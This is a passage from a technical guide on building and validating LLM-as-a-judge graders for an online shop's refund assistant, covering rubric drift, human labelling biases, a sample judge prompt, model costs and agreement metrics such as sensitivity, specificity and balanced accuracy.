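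The graders should then test the new wording on answers they have not discussed. A rule can produce agreement without improving the labels. For example, two people who failed every answer longer than 50 words and passed the rest would have a kappa of 1. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made language model judges agree more with one another but did not increase their agreement with people.

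### Criteria that change during grading

Criteria drift can make earlier labels outdated as the rubric improves. Some of the nine developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* experienced this drift while grading names extracted from tweets. Each had up to 40 minutes and 100 outputs. They gave outputs a thumbs up or down while a tool suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks to match their grades. One developer noticed that some outputs repeated the hashtag #Nike and others just said "Nike". The developer had to rethink whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

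Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. Both habits are a problem for a labelled set. If graders change their minds but leave the old labels unchanged, the set contains two standards. If they stick to the old standard for consistency, the later labels are wrong too.

The nine participants worked for less than an hour, so we can't tell from their results how long drift lasts in a real project. The shop can guard against drift with little extra work by treating the first 20 or 30 labels as practice, settling the rubric, and then grading those answers again, mixed in with new ones. If it records the rubric's version beside each label, it can tell which labels to review after a later change. Three of the nine also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while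 giving a single grade, which is another reason to label each check separately.

### Answers with two defensible grades

Graders can disagree even when they have a careful rubric. For example, a customer writes "can i return kettle" without giving a date, and the assistant explains the 30-day rule but doesn't ask for the order number. A grader could pass the answer because it is accurate, or fail it because the customer has to write again. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single grader can find more than one grade reasonable. Most labelling forms allow only one grade, which loses information. If 60 of 100 graders choose "pass", the labels don't show whether all 100 found both grades reasonable or none did.

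Forcing graders to pass or fail every answer can lead a team to pick the wrong judge. In a set of 100 answers, 20 might be defensible either way, and the graders might fail all 20. Judge A matches the graders on the 80 clear answers but passes the 20 borderline ones, so it agrees with them 80% of the time. Judge B also fails the borderline answers but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees 85% of the time. The team would choose Judge B, although adding one sentence to the rubric might have corrected Judge A.

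Guerdan and colleagues compared this forced-choice method with one in which graders mark every grade they consider reasonable. Across 11 grading tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse in later use, such as filtering out harmful text, than judges selected using the multiple-grade labels. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at grading toxicity and Mistral Small ranked seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first when graders could mark multiple grades.

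However, the researchers had no human data of the second kind, so they simulated it. They assumed that a person who chose one grade would also have accepted the other at a rate within the range they had measured in the judges. The 31% is also the worst case they found, so a typical team would probably lose less.

The easiest remedy is a third option, "either grade is defensible", with clear instructions on when to use it. The manager can then decide once how to count such answers. Unlike the vague middle of a five-point scale, this option has a single defined meaning. Graders should not use it to avoid deciding factual questions that have only one answer, such as whether 14 March is day 32. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* treats disagreement on matters of taste as information worth keeping, but disagreement on checkable, high-stakes facts as a reason to call in an expert.

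### What human graders miss

Graders can also agree and be wrong, especially about facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in text from several language models and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, while the researchers, who carefully checked a subset, found them in 20.3%. When the models were told to sound authoritative, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

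The crowdworkers also tended to give higher overall scores to outputs that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because better outputs sound more assertive. They preferred longer answers too, until the answers became repetitive. A bad first impression also seems to have lowered their grades on unrelated criteria. When the researchers included answers to a different question, crowdworkers marked them as less factual as well as less relevant, even though an irrelevant answer can be true.

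For the shop, the dangerous answer is therefore a confident one, such as "I've issued your refund and it will arrive on Thursday." The labelling page should show the order date and refund record beside each answer so that graders can check the claim.

Tired graders may also stop thinking about each item. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people through successive batches of labelling. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was also falling most steeply. This doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause, but short sessions are an easy precaution.

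### Labels before verdicts

Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire argues in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that when the judge grades first and people correct its mistakes, the correction turns into rubber-stamping. People who see a grade before forming their own opinion tend to stay close to it (an effect called anchoring), and under time pressure they simply accept it. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. If the team then puts the "corrected" labels into the judge's prompt as examples, the prompt presents the judge's own errors as human labels. Chrome for Developers, however, lists correcting the judge's grades among its time-saving tips, saying that verifying is faster than judging from scratch.

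Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing labellers a model's suggestions can distort an evaluation. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, people who worked without help chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. People who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

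The effect on GPT-4's apparent accuracy was just as large. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels had not changed. People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without any, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

These labelers were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts might be less swayed by a model's suggestions. Some of the suggestions may also have been right, since there was no answer key. Even so, the labels could not serve as an independent check on the judge, because some of their agreement with it would come from its own suggestions. A team that suspects its labels were influenced this way can compare labels that people made alone with labels that people made by verifying a model's, as Dietz and colleagues (2025)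 suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*.

The judge can still help after people have graded. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after they had judged for themselves, and the model caught some examples they had missed. But people can be swayed at this stage too. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), graders who rated a chatbot's reply and then saw GPT-4's list of problems moved their ratings towards the model's. The shop should therefore keep the first label and send any proposed change to the other grader, without saying which grade came from the judge. It should also recheck some answers on which the judge and the person agreed, because correcting only the disagreements can raise their agreement but never lower it.

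Dietz also criticizes independent grading because it is slow and because people are bad at reducing a long answer to a single score. She suggests instead that experts list the facts an answer should contain and that a model look for them. That could help with long reports, but a refund answer is short enough for a person to grade unaided with a few separate checks.

### Whether people are a good enough standard

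Given these faults, some researchers doubt that human labels should be the standard. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The two results conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of different ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from one model. The researchers propose testing judges for consistency instead. A good judge should prefer the same answer when the order changes, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Their full test costs less than $7, compared with an estimated $82,000 for people to make the same comparisons.

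The human figures, including the 33.2%, reflect ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of order, because the researchers gave the two orders to different people. They compared each judge only with itself, yet ten of the 13 judges were still less consistent than the people on the harder set.

Consistency is also a weaker requirement than correctness. A judge that always preferred the longer answer, or the one that promised store credit, would pass both tests perfectly. Feng and colleagues show that more consistent judges tend to be more accurate, but LLMBar, one of the two benchmarks they use to show this, takes its correct answers from human annotators. A team can therefore use consistency tests to reject a bad judge without collecting labels, but it still needs labels to find out whether a consistent judge is right.

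The shop can also check some of its labels against the calendar and its database, which show whether a return is late and whether a refund went out. The manager can correct any label that contradicts them, and the graders can focus on what the records don't show, such as whether the customer would have understood the explanation.

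## Writing the judge

Code can also take work away from the judge by checking answers against the calendar and the database and by counting their words. A language model often gets such questions right, but its reasons may still be wrong.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested judges on two simulated HR tools, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four models wrote 320 texts, and the same four judged them against yes-or-no questions about length, content and tone, giving a reason each time. Each judge graded every text 90 times at temperature zero. On average, more than 99% of the repeated verdicts agreed, but the reasons were much less stable. For the word limits, only 19% of runs on one tool and 30% on the other gave the most common reason, because a judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next. That share was above 90% for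 finding listed items, such as an employee's skills, and between 35% and 83% for tone and style.

Some of this variation is harmless. A judge that calls a text energetic because of the word "transform" on one run and "lead" on the next may be right both times. But if it counts 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, at least one count is wrong. A judge that miscounts will still reach the right verdict on a text well under the word limit, so its wrong verdicts would mostly be on texts near the limit, where the refund assistant most needs checking. Shergadwala measured consistency, not accuracy, and the models tested are now old. Newer models may count better, but code costs less and doesn't miscount, so it still makes sense to follow the study's advice and use code for whatever it can verify, keeping judges for meaning and style.

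Code can also prepare facts for the judge. If the shop's software calculates that the customer wrote on day 32 and puts that number in the prompt, the judge doesn't have to count days across the end of February. That leaves three questions for judges: whether the answer promises something the shop won't do, whether it gives a clear reason, and whether what it says about a refund matches the shop's records.

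### A judge for promises

Here is a full prompt for the first question. The shop's software fills in the parts in braces.

```
You check answers from an online shop's support assistant.

CRITERION
The answer offers or promises only what the shop's policy allows.
Ignore tone, length and clarity. Other checks cover those.

POLICY
Customers can return an item for a full refund up to and including
day 30 after purchase. The date of the customer's message counts.
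After day 30 there is no refund. The shop never gives exchanges or
store credit. Support staff cannot make exceptions.

RECORDS
Item: {item}. The customer wrote on day {days_since_purchase}.

VERDICTS
PASS: The policy allows everything the answer offers, or the answer
offers nothing. Saying that the shop does not give store credit is
not an offer.
FAIL: The answer offers, promises or hints at something the policy
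rules out. One such offer is enough, however polite the answer is.
UNKNOWN: The answer offers something that the policy neither allows
nor rules out, and nothing that the policy rules out.

EXAMPLES (a lamp, day 44)
Answer: "The 30 days are over, so I can't refund the lamp, and we
don't give store credit."
Reason: It mentions store credit only to say the shop doesn't give it.
Verdict: PASS

Answer: "I can't refund the lamp, but I'll ask a colleague to make
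an exception."
Reason: Staff cannot make exceptions, so the customer would wait for
something that won't happen.
Verdict: FAIL

Answer: "I can't refund the lamp, but our workshop will repair it
free of charge."
Reason: The policy says nothing about repairs.
Verdict: UNKNOWN

CUSTOMER'S MESSAGE
{message}

ANSWER TO GRADE
{answer}

First quote the offer that matters most, or write "none". Then
explain in one or two sentences whether the policy allows it. Then
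give the verdict. Return only JSON in this form:
{"quote": "...", "reason": "...", "verdict": "PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN"}
```

For three answers about the day-32 kettle, the judge should return something like this:

| Answer | Quote | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, the 30 days ran out on 12 March, so I can't take the kettle back." | none | The answer refuses the return and offers nothing else. | PASS |
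| "I can't refund it. As it's unopened, I've added store credit for the full price to your account instead." | "I've added store credit for the full price" | The shop never gives store credit. | FAIL |
| "I can't refund the kettle after 30 days. If it develops a fault, the manufacturer's guarantee still covers it." | "the manufacturer's guarantee still covers it" | The policy doesn't mention a manufacturer's guarantee. | UNKNOWN |

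The third answer may be good advice, but the judge can't verify that from the policy. The manager can look up the kettle's guarantee and grade the answer herself. If such answers are common, an engineer can add the guarantee terms to the records in the prompt.

### What each part does

The policy text matters most. Without it, the judge would have to go by what shops usually do, and many give store credit. Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* on hamel.dev lists missing context among the common mistakes in judge prompts. Some information should stay out, however. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing judges an earlier judge's score next to the output compromises their independence, much as a model's suggestions sway human labellers. The prompt should also not reveal which version of the assistant wrote the answer.

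Graded examples show the judge what counts as a good answer. Husain helped the software company Honeycomb evaluate an assistant that turns plain-English questions into database queries. The judge's prompt contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and three example queries, each with a critique and a grade from the company's expert. One query was meant to find the slowest trace (the record of a single request) but returned only the longest duration. A judge could easily miss that error without the critique. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with the expert more than 90% of the time. Husain says most faulty judge prompts have poor examples, which lack critiques, have critiques that are too terse, or vary too little.

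Examples are most useful for near misses. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* includes a motto for a children's dinosaur playground, "Experiencing the prehistoric era." It fits the theme, but the graders failed it because it is too formal for a "loud" and "fun" brand. The offer to ask a colleague in the refund prompt is another near miss, which a judge might mistake for good service without the example. Including both passes and failures also avoids implying that one verdict is normal.

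It's less clear how much detail helps. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models as judges, using three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges used verified answers to grade a model's answers to 600 very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. The longest prompt added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. It hardly changed accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors the judges made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The longest prompt would therefore suit a shop that worries more about its judge missing false promises than about false alarms.

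Vaugrante and Hagendorff nevertheless recommend minimal prompts, because they are cheaper and about as accurate. That makes sense when the judge only has to compare an answer with a verified one. The refund prompt has to state rules that a model can't infer, such as this shop's ban on exceptions, but it could probably leave out general advice to be careful and fair.

The UNKNOWN verdict follows Anthropic's advice to let the judge decline to decide when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make something up. Judges won't necessarily overuse this option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three general models a similar option and told them to use it rarely, and each chose it for fewer than 1% of 5,003 verdicts. The shop should count UNKNOWN verdicts separately, because treating them as passes or failures would distort the pass rate.

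The judge gives its reason before its verdict because a language model writes its reply in order, so a reason written afterwards can't influence the verdict. Working through the problem first also helped GPT-4 grade math answers. Many current models reason privately before they write anything, so the order probably matters less for them. A written reason still helps an engineer find a badly worded rule, but Shergadwala's word counts show that it may not reliably explain the judge's decision. Asking for a quotation lets the shop use code to check that the quoted words appear in the answer.

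The fixed format lets software read the verdicts. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, has its judges fill in a set form and repeats a failed request up to three times. Some requests will still fail, and how a team records them affects the score. The software that Rao and Callison-Burch used recorded three failed requests as "criterion not met". *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, gives an answer zero when its evaluation fails. Both methods penalise the system under test for a technical fault in the grading. Repeating the request and reporting any remaining failures separately would be fairer.

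### One criterion at a time

The refund prompt grades one answer on one criterion. A pairwise version would not show whether both answers broke the policy, and it would also need stated criteria. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) criticises a prompt that only asks which response is better, because it names no criteria, requires no reasoning and invites bias from answer order. The paper's improved version asks for scores on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, with a short justification for each, and allows a tie.

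That version still puts four criteria into one request, whereas Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each. One reason is the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the grades for others. For example, a judge may overlook an answer's false promise because the answer is courteous. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 judges that scored essays. By its original measure, the judges clearly showed more halo than the less affected group of human raters and about as much as the more affected group. When the researchers put people and judges on a common scale, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. This suggests that judges are prone to the effect, but perhaps no more than people are, although the researchers warn that the result depends heavily on the method.

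Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive general models were not clearly better judges when they graded one criterion per request than when they graded the whole rubric in one request. The models graded outputs from seven public benchmarks that people had already graded, including chemistry answers, health advice, essays and conversations. The researchers compared them with Jev, a specialised judge whose verdicts were held fixed. The general models were significantly better or worse than Jev in 8 of 27 comparisons when they saw one criterion at a time, and in 7 of 27 when they saw the whole rubric.

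Grading criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests as grading them together, but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text a model writes, including its private reasoning, and the model has to write something about each criterion either way.

For the shop, separate judges are worth the extra cost mainly because they are easier to maintain. An engineer can reword the rule about promises without affecting the verdicts on clarity, and can check each judge against its own set of labels. Also, a failed request loses only one verdict.

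But errors add up when an answer has to pass every check. If each of the three judges has a sensitivity of 0.90 and their errors are independent, an answer that is good in every respect has only a 73% chance (0.90³) of passing all three. The shop should therefore report the three pass rates separately, and measure the accuracy of the combined verdict before using it.

### Reference answers and checklists

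A reference answer helps most when the judge can't reliably find the right answer itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual questions that the judge may not know enough about. GPT-4 graded the math answers best when it had one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges all had the verified answer and were right 96.5% of the time on average, even though many of the questions were probably too hard for them to answer alone. That figure may be too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on it, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct. They settled only the other 47 questions by hand. They also didn't test any judge without the verified answer, so the study can't show how much it helped.

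The policy and the records already give the promise judge most of the information a reference answer would. Adding one might make the judge fail good answers because they are worded differently.

A checklist avoids that problem by listing what a good answer to a particular question must contain. For *BLUEX v2*, a model turned the official answers to 880 exam questions into short lists of criteria. The judge saw the criteria without the official answer, marked each one as met or not, and cited the relevant passage. The same model wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was itself tested on the benchmark, so its grading could favour its own answers. *GIM* calls for each item to be unambiguous, possible to assess and independent of the other items, and to test only one thing.

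A checklist for the kettle might read:

- The answer says the shop won't refund the kettle.
- It says that the 30-day period has ended.
- It gives the date, 12 March.

The items also allow partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several parts. An assistant that correctly refuses the refund but omits the date has done better than one that grants the refund.

A checklist alone doesn't make a judge reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch had three general models grade chemistry answers with a checklist for each question, and the models matched the teaching assistants' grades on only 76% to 79% of the items. Someone also has to write the checklists, which is manageable for the shop's 40 refund cases but not for thousands of live conversations. Those need general criteria, such as the one about promises.

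### What a score adds

The judge should use pass or fail, as the people labelling the shop's answers do, so that the shop can compare the judge's verdicts with their labels directly. Some evidence also suggests that judges can't make much use of a long scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, the ten levels fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The paper therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for its own judge.

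In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. Their judges rated about 500 sentences for positivity and about 500 for toxicity. With scales of 0–1 (in decimals) and 0–100, the average error was 0.44 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Error was measured against the average rating of 10 to 15 people, which can fall between whole numbers, so finer scales had a natural advantage. They would not have this advantage on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer promises store credit.

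The numbers used for the scale can also shift the scores. On a scale from −3 to 3, the same judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Changing only the scale moved one judge's average score by 0.93 points. Explaining what each level means reduced the problem.

Human graders can follow conventions that even a well-described scale leaves out. Rao and Callison-Burch included essays by English learners, which trained raters had graded on five levels. The raters placed 36.3% of their grades in the top two levels, and none of the three general models placed more than 4.2% there. The researchers suspect the raters followed conventions missing from the written rubric. If the shop does use a scale to grade clarity, it should give the judge a graded example at every level.

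### Choosing the judge model

Husain uses the most powerful model the budget allows. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest cheaper models and low reasoning effort. Their results support low effort, since raising it to medium changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried high effort, which doubled the cost for one model but changed none of their main conclusions. Neither study turned reasoning off completely, so a model without it might do worse.

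The choice of model mattered more than the prompt or the effort setting, and it mainly affected the kind of error the judge made. On 124 exam answers that nearly all the judges graded alike, three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been more lenient because another Gemini model had written the answers. The best model for rating sentences varied with the prompt and scale, with five different models coming first on positive or negative tone and six on toxicity.

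A third option is a smaller model trained specifically to judge. Two examples are Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Perplexity's Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Both take an output and a list of criteria and return a probability for each permitted verdict, without giving reasons. Compared with the three general models, Jev was significantly better in 4 of 27 comparisons and worse in 4, while the Decider was better in 8 and worse in 5. The Decider's training data included human grades from one of the seven benchmarks, which may have helped it there.

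Rao and Callison-Burch recorded what each judge cost in September and October 2026. The table gives the cost of 1,000 verdicts, each on one criterion. Some of the figures come from the cost ratios they published.

| Judge | One criterion per request | Whole rubric per request | One criterion, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | $0.20 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | $0.68 | $1.18 |
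| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | $2.30 | $8.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.95 | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.85 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12.45 | | |
| Jev | | $0.013 | |
| Perplexity's Decider | | $0.012 | |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 11 times as much as Luna, and was more accurate on health advice (79.6% against 70.4%) but slightly less accurate on chemistry answers (76.1% against 77.8%). The last three general models in the table are the more expensive versions from their makers, and using them did not change the overall results.

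If the shop grades 2,000 answers on three criteria, it needs 6,000 verdicts. At these rates they cost about $2.20 with Luna, $25 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8 cents with Jev. Including a 500-word returns policy in every prompt would add roughly 14 cents per 1,000 verdicts with Luna. The manager's time costs far more than any of this, so the shop can start with a strong general model whose reasons help the engineer improve the prompt, then switch to a cheaper model if it agrees with the human labels equally well. Jev makes most sense once the criteria are settled and the volume is large. TypeSafe warns that Jev may take negation literally, so the shop should first try it on answers such as "we don't give store credit".

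Training its own judge would probably not be worth the shop's effort. Husain prefers to spend that effort on the system that serves customers, and makes an exception mainly for small classifiers with a narrow task.

### Fixing the version

A judge is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant only if the judge stays the same. But a provider can put a new model behind a name that has no date or version number, such as "latest", and the pass rate may then change even though the assistant hasn't. Most of the model names that Rao and Callison-Burch used had no fixed version, and they warn that later requests under the same names may return different verdicts. They also sent their requests for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies, and 11 companies ran the model for them.

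The shop should use a dated version of the judge model if one exists, and run it through the same provider every time. It should save the model version, prompt version, settings and date with each verdict. When the provider retires the model, the shop has to check the replacement against the human labels before regrading the old answers.

A judge's verdicts, like the assistant's answers, can still vary at temperature zero. The model always chooses the most likely next word at this setting, but its calculations can have tiny rounding differences depending on which other requests the provider processes in the same batch. When two words are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model chooses, and that may change everything it writes afterwards. Shergadwala cites work by Atil and colleagues that found accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs with settings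 meant to remove randomness. In a test of 18 verdicts by Chrome for Developers, a few changed, although it tells readers that a judge at temperature zero is "100% consistent".

Some models don't offer the setting. GPT-5.6 Luna always ran at a temperature of 1, and when Rao and Callison-Burch had it grade 82 items twice, it repeated its verdict on 71. Jev was steadier: over five passes through the chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, always on items where it had put the chance of a pass close to 50%. Before relying on a judge, the shop can grade the same 50 answers several times and read the ones whose verdicts change. If many of them depend on the same phrase, such as "hints at" in the definition of a failure, the engineer should reword it.

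## Checking the judge against human labels

The shop now has 200 labelled answers and a judge for promises. Thirty of the answers supply examples for the judge's prompt, 85 are for revising the prompt, and 85 are set aside until the judge is finished.

### The revision loop

An engineer runs the judge on the 85 revision answers and lists every answer where the verdict differs from the human label. She compares the judge's reason with the grader's, changes the prompt, and runs the judge on all 85 again, because a change that corrects one verdict can make another wrong.

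Suppose the judge and the graders disagree on 14 answers in the first run. In six, the assistant wrote something like "send it back and we'll take a look". The judge passed these answers, but the graders failed them for hinting that the shop might accept a late return. The engineer adds an example of such a hint to the prompt, inventing one about a different item rather than copying one of the 85 answers. In another five, the judge failed answers that offered to email a returns label. The shop does send labels, but the policy text in the prompt doesn't mention them, so she adds a line saying so. In the last three, the grader seems to have overlooked a promise at the end of a long answer, so she asks the other grader to check them.

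She stops when none of the remaining disagreements has a cause she can write a rule for. Then she runs the finished judge once on the 85 untouched answers and reports that result.

Husain's guide on hamel.dev describes checking a judge against an expert's grades at Honeycomb. He sent the company's expert, Phillip Carter, a spreadsheet with each customer question, the query the assistant had written, and the judge's critique and grade. Carter added his own critiques and grades, and Husain used the differences to revise the judge's prompt. The judge's agreement with Carter reached over 90%, which it could not have done by passing everything, because about half of the queries were failures. However, Carter could see the judge's critiques, which may have drawn his grades towards the judge's, and the figure comes from the revision rounds rather than a separate final check. The critiques also helped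 Carter, who realised "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases."

After the first two rounds, Husain looks for more answers like the ones the judge got wrong and adds a few random ones. This finds faults faster, but it makes each batch harder than the last, so agreement can fall even as the judge improves. The engineer should compare versions of the judge's prompt on the same answers to see progress.

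Husain has seen the loop stall when a product is advertised as able to do anything a user wants, and when a team expects more agreement than the task allows. In those cases, he relies more on human grading.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the shop has collected a larger final set, with 100 answers that people passed and 100 that they failed, and the judge grades them like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
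|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People fail | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The first row gives the judge's sensitivity, 0.90, and the second gives its specificity, 0.70. The judge's labels match the human labels on 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%.

In live conversations, far more than half of the answers are good. Suppose 90% are. Out of 200 answers, the judge passes 162 of the 180 good ones and fails 14 of the 20 bad ones. It now agrees with people on 176 answers, or 88%, although the judge has not changed. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would look better, because it would agree with people on 180 answers, or 90%.

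| | This judge, half of answers good | This judge, 90% good | Passing everything, 90% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

A judge that passes every answer gets a kappa of 0. But kappa also falls when bad answers become rarer, as it does with two human graders. Here it falls from 0.60 to 0.47. A team that requires a minimum kappa could therefore accept a judge on a balanced set and then reject it on live conversations.

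Two recent papers report judges that agreed closely with human labels but missed most or all of the faulty items. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the human labels agreed on whether the description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. The judge had called every response faithful, so the three disagreements were the three inaccurate responses, and kappa was zero. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is supposed to be grammatical. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%), but a panel of three models found only about 11% of the faulty pairs. Agreement was high because most pairs were fine and the models rarely objected to any.

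Husain recommends measuring precision and recall when one grade is much more common. Recall for good answers is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of a judge's verdicts of one kind that people agree with, and it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. On the balanced set, 70 of the 80 answers that the judge fails are actually bad (88%), but on live conversations only 14 of 32 are (44%). The manager can therefore expect more than half of the live answers that the judge fails to be fine when she reads them.

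### One number for choosing a judge

To rank several candidate judges, a team may want a single number. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80

A judge that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and so does one that flips a coin. In this example, balanced accuracy stays at 0.80 whether 50% or 90% of the answers are good. Norman and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Collot and colleagues whose title calls balanced accuracy "the right metric for evaluating LLM judges". The paper explains the metric through Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.60 in this example.

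J has a practical meaning for anyone comparing two versions of a system. If the share of good answers is *p*, the judge's pass rate is

0.90*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.60*p*

When the true pass rate rises from 80% to 90%, the judge's pass rate rises only from 78% to 84%. Because of its errors, the judge shows only 60% of any real improvement. The judge with the highest J, and so the highest balanced accuracy, shows the largest share of a real difference. This assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, which a team has to check.

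Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, but one may matter more to the shop. A judge with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90 also scores 0.80. It would miss 10% of false promises and wrongly fail 30% of good answers. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, had to choose between judges that made different kinds of error. DeepSeek agreed with a human grader on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the grader, DeepSeek tended to be too strict and Claude too lenient. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly because its errors would make their results look worse. They then graded everything again with Claude, and their conclusions held. The shop should report sensitivity and specificity separately and use balanced accuracy only to make a shortlist.

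### How many bad answers the check needs

Specificity depends only on the answers that human graders marked as failing, and there may be few of them. The table shows how uncertain the specificity estimate is when a judge catches exactly 70% of the bad answers in sets of different sizes.

| Bad answers in the labelled set | Caught by the judge | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
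| 20 | 14 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

A random sample of 200 live answers would contain about 20 bad ones, too few for the shop to tell whether its judge misses half of them or one in seven. The sample would also contain about 180 good answers, enough to place sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.94. With only three bad responses, as in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, an estimate of the miss rate is almost worthless, because a judge that catches half of such errors on average would still miss all three one time in eight.

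The shop therefore has to search its logs for more bad answers. Labelling only the answers that the judge fails would hide the bad ones that it passes, but *Damage Predicts Recovery* shows a way to use verdicts to choose what to label without this problem. Two judges graded 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. A researcher who could not see either verdict labelled all the disagreements and another 252 responses drawn from the 2,748 on which the judges agreed. Each agreed case then counted for about 11, to restore the true proportions. With this method, half of the labels go to cases where at least one judge must be wrong. Its weakness is that errors shared by both judges appear only among the agreed cases, where a single error shifts the result as much as about 11 disagreements do.

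Neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on the share of answers that are good, but specificity does depend on which mistakes the assistant makes. Suppose that 40 of the shop's 100 bad answers openly promise store credit and 60 only hint at an exception, and that the judge catches 38 of the first group and 32 of the second. Its specificity is 0.70. If hints make up 80% of the bad answers in live conversations, its specificity there will be about 0.62. A new prompt that removes the open promises but leaves the hints would lower the judge's specificity even though the judge hasn't changed.

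### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Some teams pick a judge because it agrees well with people on a public benchmark, and don't check it themselves. Norman and colleagues tested how far such benchmark results carry over. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers, collecting about 541,000 verdicts in 118 runs. Every judge ran at temperature zero with the same prompt template.

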